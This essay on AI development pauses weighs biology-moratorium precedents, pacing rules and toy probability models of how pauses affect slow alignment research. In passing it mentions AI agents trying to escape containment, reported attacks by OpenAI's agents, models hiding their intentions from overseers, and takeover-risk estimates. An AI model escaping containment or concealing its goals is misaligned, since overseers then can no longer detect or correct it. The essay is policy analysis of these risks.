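The other case began on 17 October 2014, when the US government stopped funding experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, but NIH later let ten of them continue. Over the next three years, a contractor wrote a risk assessment of about a thousand pages, the National Academies held two public meetings, and a government advisory board produced recommendations. On 19 December 2017, the health department published a procedure for reviewing such experiments and NIH lifted the pause. The pause does not seem to have produced any counterpart to Curtiss's bacterium that would make the experiments safer.

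Three things probably account for the difference. The most important is the condition for resuming research. After Asilomar, scientists needed a weakened strain to do certain experiments, so they had a strong reason to build one. The virologists were waiting for officials to agree on a policy, and nothing they did in the laboratory would have ended the pause much sooner.

The molecular biologists also had a precise target that anyone could test, which was that no more than one cell in 100 million should survive. They could make the bacterium safer without compromising their research, because it was only a container for the DNA they wanted to study. In the virus experiments, the researchers wanted to study the dangerous properties themselves, so they could not have used a harmless substitute.

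The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic fit the same pattern.

| What stopped | How long | What had to happen first | What people mainly produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | About 7 months, longer for the riskiest | Rules for containment, including weakened strains | Guidelines and a safer bacterium |
| Funding for some virus research, 2014 | 3 years and 2 months | A government policy on reviewing experiments | Reviews and a review procedure |
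| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, 2026 | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | Isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, 2026 | At least 6 weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | Not yet known |

In each pause that has ended, people worked on whatever would let them start again. That incentive could help slow alignment research. If a pause on AI could end only when researchers understood how a system's goals change as it becomes more capable, thousands of people would have a reason to work on the theory of agents. If the condition were weaker, they would do only the minimum needed to meet it.

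But neither moratorium produced slow research. Curtiss's weakened bacterium was an engineering project with a clear specification, and a good laboratory finished it in less than two years. An ambitious theory of agents has no specification, because finding the right definitions is most of the problem. The closest parallel in AI to Curtiss's work is the effort to contain and monitor models. Even that is harder, because AI agents can look for a way out, as OpenAI's did, and a bacterium doesn't.

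In other ways AI looks more like the virus research. The capabilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it useful, so there may be no weakened version that satisfies both safety researchers and customers. But the US government could stop the virus experiments by withholding grants, whereas AI companies raise their own money, and a government would have to use the law or control their chips to stop them. Much more money is also at stake than in either earlier case. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, started only in 1976, after the moratorium had ended, while Anthropic was already worth close to $1 trillion in June 2026. Its staff and investors have much more to gain from an early restart than the scientists at Asilomar did.

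### Would a long pause bring new people in?

The most optimistic reply is that the present distribution of effort is a poor guide to what would happen during an agreed pause. A pause of several years would show that governments took the danger seriously, and it would leave some of the world's most capable engineers without their usual work. One participant in the discussion of responsible companies expected a pause to draw an enormous number of people from outside the leading companies into the research, partly because whoever made the systems safe would unlock their economic value. The participant thought the companies would not need to do most of the research.

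A small share of these people would make a large difference to slow agendas. More than 1,300 employees signed the letter on pacing in July 2026. If one in a hundred of them took up theory, the field would gain 13 people, nearly doubling its size by the low estimate in the table above.

Campaigners for a pause might help bring public money to alignment, as climate campaigners helped bring about huge investment in clean energy. The OpenAI researcher doubted the comparison. A government that pays for solar power can see how much electricity it gets, but in alignment progress is hard to measure, money is less of a constraint, and the problem changes faster. A pause would deal with the last difficulty but not the first two. Officials who have to justify their spending would probably prefer projects with results they can show, and in alignment those are mostly tests and repairs of current models.

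Newcomers also need training, and only a few people can provide it. Suppose each experienced researcher trains one newcomer over three years, and the newcomers then do the same, so the field doubles every three years. If this growth starts today and output again rises with the number of researchers to the power 3/4, the effect on the slow programme would be as follows.

| Chance that the slow programme finishes in time | No delay | One extra year | Ten extra years |
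| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The field stays the same size | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| The field doubles every three years | 0% | 7% | 100% |

The 100% figure is too high because it leaves out the time researchers spend teaching and depends on extra people speeding up every step. If the work contains a long chain of steps that nobody can shorten, the improvement would be much smaller. But this kind of growth helps slow research far more when the delay is long, so the optimistic reply supports a ten-year agreement much better than it supports the delays of weeks or months that companies have tried so far.

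Whether the time goes to slow research also depends on what the new arrivals choose to do. Anthropic's engineers moved to security because the company told them to, and they could go back when they had finished. Somebody who spends three years learning the theory of agents has to believe that the pause will last long enough for the training to be useful, and that the work will still be worth doing if the pause ends sooner.

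## What rules could direct a slowdown's time to long-run research?

Without rules, companies would probably spend most of a slowdown on products and urgent repairs. A government that orders a slowdown could also regulate how companies use the freed chips and engineers. But the people who have proposed such rules mostly want to slow companies down or make the next few models safer, and a rule could do both without helping theoretical alignment research.

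### A quota for published safety research

The AI Futures Project would require each leading company to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research. Deciding what counts is difficult because a lot of safety work also improves the product, and the company knows far more about each experiment than an inspector does.

The group proposes that auditors check whether the work is public, not whether it is really about safety. A company that used its quota to make models more capable would pay for all the chips while its competitors could read the results for free, so it would have little reason to cheat. Competitors could also easily spot any cheating.

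The quota would start at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish their results and, by default, their code. They could withhold code that revealed a model's design, and researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability advance was made public. Once the rule was producing safety progress without too much capability progress, the government would raise the quota to about 25%. A company could also meet the quota by donating compute to safety non-profits.

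Requiring publication may make the research less relevant. A company won't want to run a public experiment on its best production code, because that would give the code away, so its researchers may end up studying systems unlike the ones that matter. The group also describes a private version, in which auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capability insights. This keeps researchers closer to the real systems but relies on auditors' judgment, which publication avoids. Theorists lose little under either version, because work such as defining agency doesn't involve production code.

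Gan's model raises a doubt about the proposed quota, which rises over time. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the risk from everything that follows, so Gan would have companies do relatively more safety research at the start. A gradual start still seems sensible. Gan also finds that a rule's cost depends heavily on how much safety work makes models more capable, and a small trial would help measure that effect.

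By November, Larsen and Dean had gone back to sorting research into capability work and everything else, with no minimum for safety. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. Of those 45 percentage points, about 32 go to customers and only seven to other research. Each company would regularly publish descriptions of, say, 30 of its non-capability projects, picked at random with odds proportional to their compute. A theory project that used one ten-thousandth of the non-capability compute would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one disclosure, so outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether companies were supporting slow research.

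### Theorists need colleagues more than chips

A compute quota suits research that depends on compute. In Greenblatt's formula, five times the compute roughly doubles the speed of research if labour stays the same. A mathematician looking for the right definition might have little use for extra chips except to run a better AI assistant.

Suppose that giving the slow programme five times the compute speeds it up by 3%, and that doubling its staff speeds it up by 68%, as the earlier assumption about researchers implies. If either change happened today, the programme's chance of finishing in time would be as follows.

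| Change | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 45% |
| Five times the compute | 1% | 47% |
| Twice the researchers | 17% | 93% |

The 3% is invented, and doubling the staff would help less if the work contained a long series of steps that nobody could shorten. But the compute figure would have to be wrong by a factor of about 20 for compute to matter as much as staff. Gan similarly concludes that, for safety research in general, extra compute helps relatively little when much of the progress needs no dedicated compute, and slowing capability research becomes the better option.

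A non-profit can't pay salaries with donated chips, so a simple change would be to let companies meet part of the quota in money. For every $1 billion a company spends on compute, a 5% quota is worth $50 million. Vanessa Kosoy's group costs about $200,000 per person each year, so a tenth of that $50 million would employ about 25 theorists for a year, more than the low estimate of how many there are now.

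A quota on research budgets could also support long-run research. Gan cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A company could spend that third on people, but the target wouldn't stop it from hiring only engineers to fix current models.

### Opening all AI research under a treaty

Under Plan A, nearly all AI research would be open. Anyone could see whatever a company's researchers can see and run any experiment they can run (Cotra, 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). Model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay private.

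Cotra's case for this comes from working at METR on a report about the risks of AI companies losing control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to that danger, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group at METR could discuss the material, and when the group was allowed to talk to more people, those people raised a series of new considerations. With open research, outsiders could discover risks that nobody had thought to ask about.

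Enforcement would also be easier. Regulators wouldn't need to define every edge case, because researchers at competing companies would notice when someone broke the spirit of a rule and would have a strong incentive to report it.

The main objection to open research is that it spreads capability ideas as well as safety ideas. A secret project could use a better training method that others had published and then need fewer hidden chips. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, instead forbids publishing or teaching prohibited research. Supporters of openness can reply that a company has much less reason to look for a better method if it must give the method away. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Openness looks much safer if inspectors have found nearly all the chips.

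Cotra accepts that the policy would destroy extremely valuable company secrets and give up much of the US lead over China, and expects governments to settle for a weaker system based on outside auditors. The AI Futures Project recommends full openness only as part of an international deal. For a slowdown in the US alone, it recommends opening only safety research.

Open research would help some slow agendas, such as ARC's. ARC wants to spot structure in a network as training adds it, and outside mathematicians could try this on the most advanced models without joining a company. Kosoy's work would benefit much less because it is still years away from a test on any real system. Openness would also give researchers access to models without funding their work.

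### Permission to advance when the risk is low

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said its best guess at the ideal regime was a limit on risk. Several outside assessors would get the same access as employees and estimate the chance that a company's work would cause an existential catastrophe over some future period. The government would combine the estimates and require the company to stay below a ceiling, such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. The group proposed the limit because it estimated the risk at 75% if development went at full speed.

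The advantage is that companies would slow down only when doing so made people safer. Unlike under a limit on compute, they would also have a reason to use a safer but less efficient design, or to withdraw a model caught misbehaving.

The group admitted that such a system may not adequately reward long-run research. A company gets credit at once for better monitoring because it reduces this month's risk, but a theory that will be ready in fifteen years doesn't change this month's figure. Even a company that expected to need the theory eventually would prefer a competitor to pay for it, since everyone could use the published result.

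By 30 November the same group was arguing against relying on this approach for now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a version in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. If they aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Somebody could also steal a company's algorithms before it had deployed anything dangerous.

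Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them for approval. Companies would probably carry on as before, but with official approval, and regulators might favour some over others.

This is less of a reversal than it looks. The August proposal covered everything a company does, including its security, whereas Westover mainly attacks a rule about deployment. The group had also warned in August that the system would need more preparation and that companies would put pressure on the assessors. The group mostly changed its view of what to do first. Westover wants fixed limits immediately, such as a six-month wait before new models can help with AI research, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.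 Lifland added a day later that governments should still be able to block dangerous training and releases, even though contested judgments are unavoidable.

For slow agendas, fixed limits are the safer choice because they provide time whether or not anybody can judge a half-finished theory. But Westover's second objection could also be used to argue the other way. If nobody can yet make a convincing case for a dangerous model, a regulator who really insisted on one would be imposing a halt until somebody worked out how, and theorists are among the few people working on that. Westover expects regulators to lower the standard instead, and commercial pressure makes that more likely.

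### Moving people out of automated AI research

Under IFP's if-then plan, a company that crossed a risk threshold would have incentives to move both staff and chips from automated AI research to commercial or safety work. The commercial work includes building applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The safety work includes both improving the models themselves and preparing society for attacks that use AI.

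A company could comply by moving everyone to work on customer products. Even the safety option covers work that would allow automated AI research to continue, and a company waiting to continue that research will choose the quickest work that qualifies. IFP leaves open how best to divide the resources and whether the government should try to influence the division.

A government could offer larger incentives for long-run research, for instance by paying part of the salary of anyone who moves into it for at least five years. IFP's recommendations include research programmes at two US government funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to develop technology for verifying agreements. Those agencies could run a similar programme for alignment theory without setting up a new institution.

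### A halt that ends when alignment is solved

People would probably work on whatever would end the halt, as they did during the biology moratoria, so the benefit to slow research agendas depends on the condition for lifting it.

Scher and colleagues suggest asking for a long record of solved alignment problems, which researchers might achieve by fixing a series of faults in ordinary models. They also suggest asking for a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. This is harder to get by experiment, because there would be no superintelligence to test. Researchers would need a good argument that methods tested on weaker systems would also work on superintelligence, and providing that argument is a large part of the purpose of theories of agents.

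In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) proposes other conditions as alternatives to progress on alignment itself: reliable lie detectors for AI, human brain emulations and enhanced human intelligence. If the condition were enhanced intelligence, checking whether much smarter people existed would be fairly easy, but somebody would still have to decide whether their recommendations were safe.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a condition based on even an imperfect number is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. But a measurable milestone is also likely to be one that engineers can already work towards. For example, "monitors catch 99% of attempts to deceive them" would bring in thousands of engineers. Theorists would take up a milestone like "we understand what it means for a system to have a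 goal", but they would disagree about whether they had met it.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the US-China executive council acts only by consensus, so lifting the halt would presumably require both governments to agree. A technical body would advise the council. It would have divisions for chip tracking, research controls and several other jobs, but none for judging whether alignment research has succeeded, though its head could create one. The draft doesn't say which experts would have to be part of the consensus, and because the field has a few dozen theorists, most qualified judges would be assessing colleagues or rivals.

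Requiring two governments to approve a method makes them less likely to accept one that doesn't work but more likely to reject one that does. Suppose each has a 10% chance of approving a bad method and a 30% chance of rejecting a good one. If they judge independently, the chance that both approve a bad method is 1%, but the chance that at least one rejects a good method is 51%. The delay from rejecting a good method may be acceptable when approving a bad one could kill everybody. But a government could also use its veto to gain some unrelated advantage.

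Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. That seems right about neglect but is less reassuring about a veto, because one government could remember the benefits and still be unable to persuade the other. MIRI's draft at least requires a review conference every three years, which would give researchers a regular occasion to present their results.

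### Paying for the people

Paying theorists for long enough to finish something would do more for theory than any of these rules. A researcher who has to renew a grant every two years needs results by each renewal. The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2011 that biologists whose funder gave them long appointments and tolerated early failure wrote far more of the most highly cited papers than similar scientists on ordinary grants. The biologists also had more flops, which a funder of alignment theory would have to accept.

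At the same cost per researcher as Kosoy's group, 100 theorists would cost $20 million a year, or $300 million over fifteen years. The yearly cost is less than a quarter of the $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. If the funder committed the whole sum at the start, newcomers could begin training without relying on the pause to last. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is the closest existing example, but it funds mathematical guarantees, and nothing of similar size seems to exist for theories of agents.

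Training has had some small-scale support. Abram Demski's four newcomers are one example, and MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, has placed students with Kosoy, though usually for months rather than years. A larger scheme would have to pay the mentors too, because teaching takes time away from their own research. The main proposals for pacing include little about this.

Jobs for displaced researchers have more support. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, says that a pausing company should move its staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so even a small fraction of them moving into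 theory would transform that small field.

The Soviet precedent may suit slow research better than a normal grant scheme would. Its main purpose was to stop people from doing something dangerous, so it could succeed even if years passed without a breakthrough. A government that paid former AI engineers for the same reason could let some of them study agents for fifteen years. Many would be bad at it, since skill at training large models doesn't guarantee skill at finding definitions.

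The rules also need to permit safety research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt it from limits on which models can help with AI research, but would drop the exemption if companies abused it. MIRI's draft lets the technical body approve safety evaluations that exceed the normal training limits. Theorists seldom need large training runs, so the draft's restrictions on kinds of research matter more to them. It prohibits some restricted research and classes the rest as controlled, which means officials monitor it. Putting the theory of agents in the controlled category would let that work continue under supervision.

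An exemption for new methods would also matter later. Under MIRI's draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list. If Kosoy's theory eventually led to a new kind of AI, it wouldn't be on the list, and researchers could test it only at small scale until both governments agreed to add it.

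## How should the chance of a slowdown affect what people work on now?

Nobody choosing a research project today knows whether governments will slow AI down. A researcher can work on a slow research agenda, work on a faster one, or campaign for a slowdown, and a funder can split money among the three. These choices depend on each other because slow research achieves little without extra time, and a slowdown is less useful if nobody uses the time it provides.

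### Counting a delay that might not happen

The simplest way to handle an uncertain delay is to work out the chance of finishing with it and without it, then weight the two by how likely the delay is. In the earlier example, with transformative AI four years away, ten extra years raise the fast programme's chance of finishing in time from 60% to 100% and the slow programme's from zero to 45%. If there is a 10% chance of ten extra years, and otherwise no delay, then:

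*fast programme: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100% = 64%*

*slow programme: 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 45% = 4.5%*

The possible delay raises each programme's chance of finishing by about four percentage points, but the fast programme is still 14 times as likely to finish. Shorter delays are easier to get and favour the fast programme more. For example, a 30% chance of one extra year would raise the fast programme's chance of finishing to 66% and leave the slow programme's at zero.

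Slow research could also get extra years without any policy to delay AI. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that we can't tell from the evidence when AI will transform the world, so people should plan for a wide range of dates. Suppose there is also an independent 15% chance that transformative AI takes fourteen years even without a pause. The slow programme then has a 23.5% chance of getting its fourteen years and a 10.6% chance of finishing. Someone who thinks a pause is very unlikely can therefore still have a reason to support slow research.

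### What one more researcher adds

Those figures describe whole programmes, and one person changes them only slightly. If each programme worked 10% faster, the fast one's chance of finishing would rise by 7.2 percentage points and the slow one's by 0.7, so by this measure extra effort helps fast research about ten times as much.

But a method that is finished in time also has to work, and it matters most if the other method would have failed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, in which case the fast programme's method is enough. If alignment is hard, the fast programme's method fails and the slow programme's has a 50% chance of working. The slow programme adds nothing when alignment is easy, because it finishes only if there is a pause, and then the fast programme is certain to have finished too. This correction makes slow research look worse, as the second row of the table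 shows.

Another correction favours slow research. Governments are more likely to agree to a long pause if alignment looks hard, for instance because companies keep failing to fix dangerous behaviour. Suppose the chance of a ten-year pause is 18% if alignment is hard and 2% if it is easy. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is still 10%, but a pause is now much more likely in the case where slow research matters.

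| What counts as success | Gain from 10% faster work, fast programme | Gain, slow programme | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing in time | 7.2 points | 0.7 points | 10 |
| Finishing in time with a method that is good enough | 3.6 | 0.18 | 21 |
| The same, if a pause is likelier when alignment is hard | 3.9 | 0.32 | 12 |
| The same, if there is also an 80% chance that alignment is hard | 1.6 | 0.50 | 3 |

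One person is a larger share of a small field, so the ratio is also how many times bigger the fast field must be before a newcomer does more good in the slow one. By the rough counts from 2025, between 4 and 66 times as many people trained, tested and monitored current kinds of model as worked on theory. The comparison is loose because both groups cover many separate programmes, but it suggests that slow research could be a reasonable choice for a newcomer even if a long pause is unlikely, especially for someone who expects alignment to be hard.

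The correction for when pauses happen may be too large. Governments respond to how hard alignment looks, which may differ from how hard it is. If a model hid its intentions well, alignment would look easy when it was very hard, and the pause might never come. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 are a more hopeful sign, because the bad behaviour was visible and at least one company stopped some of its training.

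### Counting the same benefit twice

It is easy to exaggerate the case for either slow research or a pause by taking the other for granted. If a ten-year pause would give the slow programme a 45% chance of finishing, a theorist who assumes the pause will happen credits the research with the full 45%. A campaigner who counts on the research then credits the same 45% to the pause. A funder who adds the two figures gets 90%, although the pause and the research together can achieve only 45%.

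To avoid this, a funder needs to estimate the current chances of a pause and of anyone paying for the slow programme. Suppose they are 10% and 20% respectively.

| What the funder secures | Chance that the slow programme finishes in time |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.9% |
| The research | 4.5% |
| The pause | 9% |
| Both | 45% |

Securing the research alone adds 3.6 points, and securing the pause alone adds 8.1. Someone who can affect only one of them should use those figures. Securing both adds 44.1 points, far more than the sum of the separate gains, so two funders who each looked at one half could both turn down a plan that was well worth funding as a whole. A funder large enough to influence both should value them together and count the benefit once.

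A pause also helps the fast programme. On the assumptions in the third row of the earlier table, raising the chance of a ten-year pause by one percentage point raises the chance that a good enough method is ready in time by about 0.3 points. Making the slow programme 10% faster has about the same effect. In a field of 30 theorists, that speedup would take roughly four more people, so someone choosing between theory and campaigning could ask whether four campaigners can raise the chance of a ten-year pause by one point.

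PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, disputes the objection that public opinion has little influence on decisions about pausing AI. It argues that visible, organised supporters change what policymakers can do without too much political risk, even when they already agree. If so, a small campaign could matter a great deal when governments are close to acting, but hardly at all otherwise.

### Greenblatt's five scenarios

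Most of the possible outcomes lie between a ten-year pause and no pause at all. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five scenarios in order of decreasing political will. Its Plan A lasts about as long as the AI Futures Project's later proposal of the same name. The last two columns of the table apply the two-programme example to these scenarios, treating the time for safety work as a delay.

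| Scenario | Time for safety work | Fast programme finishes | Slow programme finishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: strong international cooperation | 10 years | 100% | 45% |
| B: the US government secures time for safety work | 1–3 years | 80–100% | 0–10% |
| C: the leading company spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months | 63–75% | 0% |
| D: a small team inside a company gets limited compute | Very little | About 60% | 0% |
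| E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None | 60% at most | 0% |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in Plan A and 75% in Plan E. After weighing the likelihood and risk of each scenario, he advises people to focus on Plans C and D. In both, the aim is to make AIs safe enough that people can hand safety research over to them, and the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence. In Plan E, there is hardly anyone to carry out a plan, so the priority is to build political will.

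The takeover figures help explain why he doesn't put Plan A first. If Plan A had a 10% chance of happening, perfect preparation for it could cut the overall risk by at most 0.7 percentage points, because the takeover risk under Plan A is only 7%. A company in Plan C or D has much less time, so good preparation can probably reduce risk more in those cases.

But the same figures also strongly support trying to bring about Plan A. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would cut the overall risk by 0.68 points, nearly as much as that perfect preparation would. So someone could accept all of Greenblatt's numbers and still campaign for a long pause. The advice to focus on C and D is discouraging for someone on a slow agenda, since slow research has no chance in either plan in the example. However, the 7% risk in Plan A assumes that people invest heavily in safety during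 the ten years. If nobody was working on the only research that could have succeeded when the pause began, the risk might be much higher.

### Is a small chance of a long pause worth a worse backup plan?

The AI Futures Project wants to try for the long pause first. Lifland writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then to negotiate very hard for an international slowdown. In Lifland's view, the US should resume only if talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. Even then, it should go as slowly as it can without losing to China, and try to slow China down too.

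Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, also puts a global pause first, but worries that people are giving up the backup plan to get it. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the idea behind the campaign that Häggström supports. As Alexander defines it, companies, employees and countries that worry about alignment must stop regardless of what others do, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. His backup plan, a broader version of Plan C, has the most safety-minded leading companies pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would use that time to work on alignment with help from AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if a global pause fails.

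Alexander thinks opinion among people who work on AI safety has shifted too far toward a pause. Until about 2023, they mostly assumed that a global pause was unlikely and prepared for the backup plan. The public reaction to ChatGPT then gave them good reason to try for a pause, but some newcomers have never heard of the backup plan or suspect that it is a trick to speed up AI.

His trade-off is easy to write down. Let a be the chance of a long pause, S₁ humanity's chance of survival with one and S₀ its chance without one. Raising a by a small amount Δa at the cost of lowering S₀ by ΔS₀ is worthwhile when, roughly,

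*Δa × (S₁ − S₀) > (1 − a) × ΔS₀.*

If S₁ is 93%, based on Greenblatt's 7% risk, a is 10%, and S₀ is 60%, then raising the chance of a long pause by one percentage point makes up for losing about 0.37 points of S₀. If S₀ is instead 10%, it makes up for losing about 0.92 points. Alexander is right that the backup deserves a lot of protection while a pause remains unlikely. But someone who thinks only slow research can solve alignment has little reason to protect it, because a lead of a few months would be too short to finish that research.

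Much of the criticism concerns whether stopping would damage the backup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a large share of the good outcomes may come through Plan C and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C too, on balance, though he admits that extreme forms could do harm. If he is right, the reasonable forms involve no trade-off.

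Irving says Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In a better version, a company stops capability research on its own terms and resumes if the others don't follow, so it risks only part of its lead. Alexander would rather have companies agree to pause together, but Irving doubts that this is always easier to arrange. A company that promises to pause if others do has to act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing, which companies seldom do.

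There may also be very little lead to protect. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on alignment when the time comes. In the example, a month would raise the fast programme's chance from 60% to about 62%. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander, arguing that a lead lets a company take costly precautions. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. His post had a sponsor in the AI industry, though he says his views are independent. The two arguments are compatible, since a lead can be valuable even if it is too short.

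Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says the plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the race. In both, people decide that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they conclude that they should build it first. Any company can reason this way, and if several do, they may all end up with the same lead as before and an earlier deadline, which would hurt slow research most.

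Alexander, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), answers that he also puts bargaining first. He wants a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, one among the most careful companies, and he accepts that those companies might fail to agree. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the titles of these essays suggest, and is mostly about what a careful company should do while it waits for the others. Nobody yet knows whether the others would stop if one company did.

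### Should slow work start now or wait for the pause?

If a pause is unlikely, a funder might prefer to save the money and start slow research only when one begins. In the example, a ten-year pause that starts in four years gives the slow programme a 45% chance if the work starts today and a 25% chance if it waits for the pause. With a 10% chance of a pause, starting now adds two percentage points to its overall chance. At the costs reported by Vanessa Kosoy's group, employing 15 theorists for those four years would take about $12 million, and there is a 90% chance that no pause follows.

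Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers when people should do work that reduces existential risk. He looks at five influences on the answer:

- nearsightedness, because people find it hard to see which work will matter far in the future
- course setting, or choosing the right direction before investing heavily in it
- self-improvement, such as learning skills
- growth in the number of people working on the problem
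- serial depth, meaning how many steps have to follow one another

Nearsightedness favours waiting, because a theorist today may spend years on a question that turns out not to matter. The other four factors mostly favour starting early. Ord concludes that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the coming decade. He was planning for work lasting decades, and four years is much shorter, but his distinction between preparation and direct research is still useful.

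Training new researchers is the clearest case for starting early. Suppose again that each researcher trains one newcomer every three years, and that governments announce a three-year pause in year four. The slow programme would have a 29% chance of finishing if training started today, but 10% if it started with the pause. That is the same chance as with no training, because the newcomers would qualify on the day the pause ended. A ten-year pause would leave time to train people after it began. These figures leave out the time researchers would spend teaching, but the shorter the pause, the more it matters that trained people already exist.

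Finding the right questions is hard to rush, whereas AI can already do many of the proofs. A small team on a slow agenda should therefore probably spend the years before a pause writing definitions, deciding which problems matter and teaching, and leave well-defined proofs for later. A funder who saves money until the pause can pay for computers and AI assistants right away, but can't immediately hire people who understand the subject.

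This doesn't mean everyone should divide their time between slow research, fast research and campaigning. Ord thinks uncertainty about dates matters even more for the community's portfolio of work than for each person's choice. A mathematician could spend a career on theories of agents while an engineer repairs current models, and the community would still be preparing for both long and short delays. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it report that they began on opposite sides of the question and persuaded each other on many points.

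### What campaigners should say the time is for

A pause may not last long enough for campaigners to leave safety research until later. Carlsmith considers the strategy of stopping all AI progress first and working out how to do safety research once things are more secure. He says the postponed questions might become urgent quite quickly if governments couldn't keep the halt fully effective everywhere for a long period. He also criticizes people who oppose any restraint, writing that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" if humanity turns out to need a serious slowdown to survive.

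Alexander gives two possible uses for a global pause. People could develop alignment methods or ways to raise human intelligence, or they could strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. Strengthening the pause doesn't depend on any research programme succeeding, but enforcement would have to keep working for as long as the danger remains.

*Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that people may need a pause of several decades to work on problems other than AI takeover. Treating AIs well may depend on understanding consciousness. Protecting people from AI persuasion may require a theory of how philosophical reasoning works. AI may also favour the concentration of power so strongly that no good solution exists. If Dai is right, solving alignment wouldn't be enough to end the pause. The last problem is a weaker reason for a long pause than the first two, because more time would help only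 if a solution exists.

How long a pause needs to be depends on the research it is meant to allow. A year might be enough to repair and monitor current models, but a campaigner who promises that a one-year pause will produce a mature theory of agents is probably promising too much.

The policy writer Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to attempt some kind of pacing soon, perhaps after more incidents. He thinks it would be a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position, and warns that if nobody develops workable rules now, policymakers will adopt flawed ones. Research could suffer from a similar lack of preparation. Officials who suddenly have a year or ten years to fill will probably fund programmes that already have staff and a plan, so people who want slow agendas to be among them need to prepare those plans before anyone announces a pause.
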